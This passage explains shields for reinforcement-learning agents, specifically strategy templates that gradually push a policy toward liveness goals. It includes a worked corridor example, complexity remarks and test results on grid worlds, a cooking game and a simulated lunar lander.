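$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe,} \\ \mu(a) - \gamma c_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live,} \\ \mu(a) + \gamma c_H & \text{if } a \text{ is in a live group } H, \\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

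Next it sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Finally it removes every action whose probability is at most a threshold $\theta$ and rescales again. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how quickly the pressure grows, and users can change it while the system runs.

Suppose the policy in the corridor waits with a probability of 99%, and let $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.05$. After $n$ waits, the probability of leaving is

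$$\frac{0.01 + 0.1n}{1 + 0.1n},$$

except that the threshold removes "leave" at $n = 0$ and "wait" from $n = 188$ onwards. The robot leaves within its first five decisions with a probability of 60%, compared with 5% without the shield, and it has to leave after 188 waits. With $\gamma = 0.01$, it could wait up to 1,880 times.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues prove that runs from the winning region satisfy the property, with certainty if the template treats the environment as an adversary and with probability 1 if it treats the environment as random. Their version of minimal interference is weaker than the one for safety. For histories of any fixed length that can still lead to success, the shield reduces their probability by no more than a chosen amount if $\gamma$ and $\theta$ are small enough. But a small $\gamma$ also delays reaching the goal.

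The shield can also keep the average reward close to its previous level, but only if the agent can return from the goal to the places where it earns its reward. The computation also takes longer. For a property that needs $d$ priority levels, finding a template on $|Q|$ states can take time $|Q|^{d + O(1)}$, while solving a safety game takes linear time.

### How well the templates work

The researchers tested the shield on 383 small grids, where a robot trained to collect rewards also had to keep visiting a target area. A larger $\gamma$ led to more visits and less reward, especially when the target was far from the rewards. They also added random exploration to the policy without a template. In theory, such a robot visits the target infinitely often with probability 1, but in the tests it rarely visited. The template gave many more visits for a similar reward, because the robot drove to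 the target instead of reaching it by chance.

In a cooking game with up to 2.2 million states, computing the shield took about an hour. The third test used a simulated lunar lander with a policy that had learned to land safely, though not necessarily on the landing pad. These are the results of 200 runs for each version:

| Shield | Landings on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
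| none | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| strategy template | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield kept the lander from leaving the area or landing off the pad, but it did not steer the lander towards the pad. Successful landings took longer than without a shield. The template nearly tripled the success rate.

However, the proof does not cover this test. The lander's state has eight dimensions, but the shield used a 60 × 60 grid of positions in which each command moves the lander by exactly one cell. That model leaves out the lander's speed, so it is not a sound abstraction. In the test, 13% of the runs did not end on the pad.
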